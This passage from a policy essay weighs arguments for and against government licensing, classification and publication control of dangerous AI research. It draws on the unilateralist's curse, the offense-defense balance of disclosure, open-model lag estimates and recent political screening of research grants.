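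Mark and Scher conclude that both licensing and classification need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so a court would probably treat AI licensing as one of those questions.

Even with a new statute, an agency could be too slow. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60 and a final review 90 more. Together, these steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Congress could shorten the process, and some rules on military or foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment. But without public comment, researchers would lose their best chance to warn officials that a definition covered harmless work.

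Some members of Congress have proposed milder measures, including Representative Nate Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. Charlie Bullock, the memo's lead author, said it would cover models based on what they can do, thezvi reported in *The Once And Future Fable #5* in mid-2026. Capability is harder to measure than computation, but a capability rule would still cover a dangerous model trained with little computation using the university group's method.

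### Objections to the proposals

AI researchers and academic bodies seem to have published little about these plans. Scher and colleagues mostly answer objections they expect from readers. They agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it necessary because better methods would gradually make any limit on computation ineffective. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but admit that those within it may have to be "somewhat broad".

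When computer scientists faced a similar proposal, for voluntary review of cryptography papers, George Davida objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from its applications. His objection applies even more strongly to Article VIII, which would be compulsory and would require officials to separate general AI research from specialised work that uses the same methods. The division could answer researchers' questions as they arose, but that would help only those who suspected that their work might be restricted.

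Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may accept limits on dangerous work. Biologists there agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and ruled out some experiments. But they wrote the guidelines themselves and did not keep their results secret. The conference is better evidence that scientists will limit risky experiments than that they would accept an outside body's ban on publication.

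The MIRI researchers also consider whether their plan would help authoritarian governments, since it would track researchers and centralise computing. They argue that the alternative is worse, because as few as one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. They suggest keeping officials' powers narrow, making the system transparent and requiring several countries to share control. Their argument depends on superintelligence being close enough and powerful enough to justify the monitoring. Anyone who doubts either may see the monitoring as the more certain danger. Letting researchers appeal to an independent body would reduce that danger, and the treaty could allow this without weakening its limits on training.

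Opponents of regulation also worry about informal control. In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by thezvi, reports an objection from the technology-policy analyst Neil Chilson that such informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. thezvi shares this concern but supports formal approval for the largest models from the leading companies, with procedures that are hard to abuse. He thinks the government was improvising because it had not prepared reasonable rules before the crisis.

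## Arguments for government control and objections to it

Supporters of licensing or classifying AI research largely reuse arguments once made about nuclear physics, cryptography and bird flu, and their opponents have revived the old objections. The strength of either side's case depends on the finding, who else could discover it, and which officials would control it.

### Who bears the risk

Authors gain credit, better jobs and new grants soon after they publish. If someone later uses a paper to start an epidemic, its authors suffer little more than anyone else. The people at risk have no say in the decision to publish, and governments often regulate activities for that reason.

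Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a vote among the people able to take a risky step would be unfair. It would leave out everyone else who has to live with the result, including experts who never learned how to take the step because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among flu laboratories on whether to publish flu experiments would have both faults.

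But officials don't face all the consequences of their mistakes either. An official who lets a dangerous paper through may lose her job, while one who blocks a useful paper will rarely hear from the patients it would have helped. Giving officials the decision therefore replaces a bias towards publishing with a bias towards secrecy. The argument supports including outsiders in the decision more clearly than leaving the decision to a security agency.

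### What nobody can undo

Judge Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article partly because a later court could correct a wrongful ban, but nobody could undo publication.

Delay can also do permanent harm. If attackers already know about a flaw in a water plant's software, keeping the paper from the plant's engineers leaves the plant exposed, and releasing it later will not undo an attack. Temporary restrictions can last for years, as some patent secrecy orders do. The irreversibility of publication is a good reason for a short delay with a fixed end, but a weaker reason for a ban that continues until an official lifts it.

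### What only governments know

Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a weapon and what those groups can already do. A journal's referees can judge whether a method works, but usually can't tell whether anyone is trying to use it. For this reason, the American biosecurity board received a classified briefing before its second vote on the bird flu papers.

But outsiders can't check secret evidence, and the agency presenting it may have interests of its own. When the NSA warned about cryptography papers, it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Governments can partly address this by briefing outside experts who have security clearances and letting them advise or decide, though the experts would still see only what the agency chose to show them.

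### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues also give an argument for control that does not depend on anyone being selfish or careless. Suppose 20 research groups separately make the same dangerous discovery. Each wants to publish only if publication would do more good than harm, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the finding safe. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 percent.

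If *N* groups each independently have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more optimistic that group is likely to be.

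In their model, each group's estimate of a finding's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 5 percent chance of misjudgement means the harm is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the errors, so the danger is fairly plain. When the harm equals one standard deviation, each group has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it, and with four groups the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 percent.

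A government could cut the chance of a mistaken publication from 64 percent to 5 percent by having one official decide for all 20 groups, even if she was no wiser than they were, but any other single decision-maker could do the same. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest member of the group decide would remove most of the loss. Their argument supports making one decision together, which a vote among the groups would do better than an official.

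Researchers can also allow for the curse without talking to one another, by publishing only when the estimated benefit is well above zero. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two groups should each require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54, and four groups should each require at least 1. After two studies that some people thought might help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for such risks. These remedies fail if one group refuses to take part, as Joliot's did in 1939.

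Vetoes produce the opposite mistake, blocking findings that are safe and useful. If 20 reviewers must all approve such a finding, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one blocks it. The same reviewers would almost never let a dangerous paper through, so a veto makes sense where a wrong release could kill millions. For ordinary research, it would suppress a great deal of harmless work.

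Both calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, but in practice groups read the same papers and consult the same experts. The table compares 20 independent groups, 20 groups that rely on four advisers (five groups per adviser), and 20 groups that all rely on one adviser. Each group or adviser has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

| Rule | 20 independent judgements | Four shared advisers | One shared adviser |
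|---|---|---|---|
| Any group can publish: chance that a dangerous finding appears | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| Any reviewer can veto: chance that a safe finding is blocked | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| Majority vote: chance of a wrong decision | Less than one in a billion | About 1 in 2,000 | 5% |

Shared errors make both the unilateralist's curse and the veto problem less severe, but they also make a vote less useful. If all 20 groups rely on the same mistaken adviser, no group will dissent and warn the others. A government panel that consults the same adviser will probably repeat the mistake.

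National control also replaces many decisions with one only inside that country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country with the most favourable view of a finding is the most likely to allow its publication. If twenty countries each had one regulator with an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly allowing publication, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 64 percent.

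Critics object to Bostrom and colleagues' general advice to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that researchers already face strong pressure to agree with their colleagues, and that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, since most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's leaking them. But they suspect that people remember the successful mavericks better than the failures, and think that modern science already rewards independence.

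The post also claims that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor in spreading weapons technology. Joliot's decision to publish is a counterexample, because it helped start official fission research in Britain and Germany.

### Attackers and defenders

Publication can also prevent harm, because people learn what they need to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when publication helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and would have struggled to get it another way. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the result, if more people start looking for a remedy, and if a remedy exists that they can spread easily.

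Publishing a software flaw usually favours defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and deliver it through automatic updates. Mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, one building at a time. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear research, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

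Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from computer security. They thought AI misuse would often exploit social habits, which nobody can patch the way they patch software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and giving up that habit would be disruptive even if everyone knew about the trick.

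Detecting AI output may not solve the problem either. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised and found the rest harder to catch. Large technology companies also employ many AI researchers, who might discover an attack without anyone publishing it, so the companies would learn less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant share of cases. They didn't count the wider benefits of science, so their conclusion alone doesn't justify a ban.

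The AI disputes of 2026 were largely about models that find flaws in software, which defenders can patch. This makes disclosure more attractive than it was for fake voices, especially if software makers get the information first. However, a model might find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and some water plants may run old equipment that nobody updates.

The balance also differs between parts of a release. A new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps less skilled users, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model themselves. A government worried about unskilled attackers would therefore gain more by restricting the water-plant group's weights and code than by blocking its paper.

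### Rediscovery

Secrecy achieves little if other people will soon find the same thing, as the government learned when Charles Hansen published his own account of the hydrogen bomb. AI may help others make such discoveries sooner. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a talk released on 13 November 2026 that confidentiality protects technology less well than it used to, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*.

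The lag between open-weight and closed AI models is one rough measure of how fast others catch up. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

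The estimate is only a proxy for how fast a finding spreads, because it compares models' scores and does not trace their methods. The developer of an open model may match a closed model without learning how its makers built it, for example by training on its answers. A method can also spread in much less than four months when an employee takes it to a new job, even if nobody uses it in an open model until later.

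The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Some open models may have trained on the public questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. An average over many skills is even less useful for judging the lag on one dangerous method.

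Even a few months of secrecy can be useful if defenders need only a few weeks to write a patch. It would help much less if people had to learn not to trust voices on the telephone, because that would take longer. Delay also helps more against some attackers than others, since a foreign intelligence agency might rediscover a method that a criminal gang never would. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider all the likely attackers, including the less capable ones.

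They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. If every group reasons that way, all of them will publish. A researcher should ask what she would want the whole field to do. A government can turn that answer into a rule, but only for researchers under its jurisdiction.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks that one country acting alone is unlikely to contain open models, and that restrictions may push users towards unmonitored suppliers. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. Both examples show people evading controls, but neither measures how quickly a suppressed finding would reach an attacker.

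### Expertise and vague rules

Officials may also misjudge research they don't understand. In 2026 Jenna Norton, an NIH official speaking for herself, described how reviewers renegotiated existing grants for political reasons. According to R&D World's *NIH employees warn of ‘institutionalized destruction’* (2026), they sometimes asked scientists to change a study's intended outcome three years after it began. Health department staff also recommended adding genetic influences to a depression study in its fourth year. Changing a study that late can make the new data hard to compare with the old.

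Governments could reply that they can hire experts or appoint them to panels, and that researchers may be biased when they judge their own field, as in the bird flu dispute. But a panel helps only if officials listen to it and give it enough time and money.

The NIH grants also show what happens when researchers don't know the rules. Software scanned the grants for unwelcome terms, and staff asked scientists to rewrite the passages it flagged. Norton said even the staff saw only the words flagged in a given grant, never the full list. "African American" was on the list for a time, and officials later added "policy". Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official, found that the titles of more than 700 multi-year grants were changed in 2025 to avoid certain terms.

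Although the screening was for political priorities rather than danger, a secret or vague safety rule could also scare scientists away from harmless work, and the American policy on dangerous biology might do so. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing their definitions and answering questions quickly before work begins. The definitions can only be so precise, however, because an attacker may learn what to look for from a detailed description of a forbidden method.

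### Checks on laboratories

Publication also lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe note that people need some openness to hold AI laboratories responsible for the safety of their work. If a government suppressed a paper on how a company's safeguards fail, attackers would learn less, but so would customers and independent researchers who might press the company to fix the flaws.

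Confidential inspectors could do some of this checking. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, which is difficult if they can't publish either. In 2026 the American government's own AI testers stopped releasing their assessments for months. Companies also keep many secrets without being ordered to by officials. Government control could increase openness if it required companies to report safety tests they would rather hide.

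### Political use

A government that can stop dangerous research may use the same power against research it merely dislikes. Much of the recent evidence comes from American public health. #DefendResearch and Research Consulting's *From anecdote to evidence* (2026) reviews 244 scholarly and news sources on government actions, which it groups into changes to public data, pressure on institutions and limits on individual scientists. It counts 5,776 disrupted NIH grants worth $14.7 billion. It also reports that Veterans Affairs scientists needed clearance from political appointees before publishing or speaking publicly.

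The reviewers used AI to find and count passages about each kind of pressure. They found the most quotations about conditions on funding (253), followed by changes to the public record (173), according to *Report Details 'Patterns' of Trump's Censorship of Science* (Palmer, 2026). Because the counts are of quotations, an incident that many writers discussed could add more to the totals than one that few noticed. #DefendResearch is also an advocacy group, and its review is better evidence that these actions happened than of how common they were.

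The government's own statements are stronger evidence. In July 2026, six federal agencies explained under a court order how they had chosen which grants to cancel. According to a critical column in the Los Angeles Times, *Here are all the ways* (2026), they acknowledged using nonscientific considerations and AI screening. Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled* reported that another group of researchers sued NIH in September, alleging that it screened grants and applications for 235 disfavoured terms. The White House denies political motives and says it wants to award grants purely on merit.

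Supporters of control can answer that courts and legislators are able to stop abuses. A federal judge restored hundreds of grants to researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. Harvard won its case over frozen funding in September 2025. In 2026 the administration withdrew a plan for a board that could veto NIH grants on political grounds, days after several senators objected.

But researchers lose time waiting for a ruling, and some institutions reach an agreement without one. Columbia University agreed to pay $200 million and change its hiring and admissions to recover $400 million in funding, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. #DefendResearch and Research Consulting found that only about a third of the reversals they tracked were straightforward restorations.

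In these examples officials used grants, public data or their authority over government employees. None involved an export licence or a patent secrecy order, so they don't show that officials would misuse a law limited to dangerous findings. The examples are more relevant to the American biology policy, which also works through grants. Supporters of a new law can reasonably point out that officials already have these powers. A statute with narrow definitions and independent appeals might protect researchers better than the present rules, if it limited the old powers as well as adding new ones.
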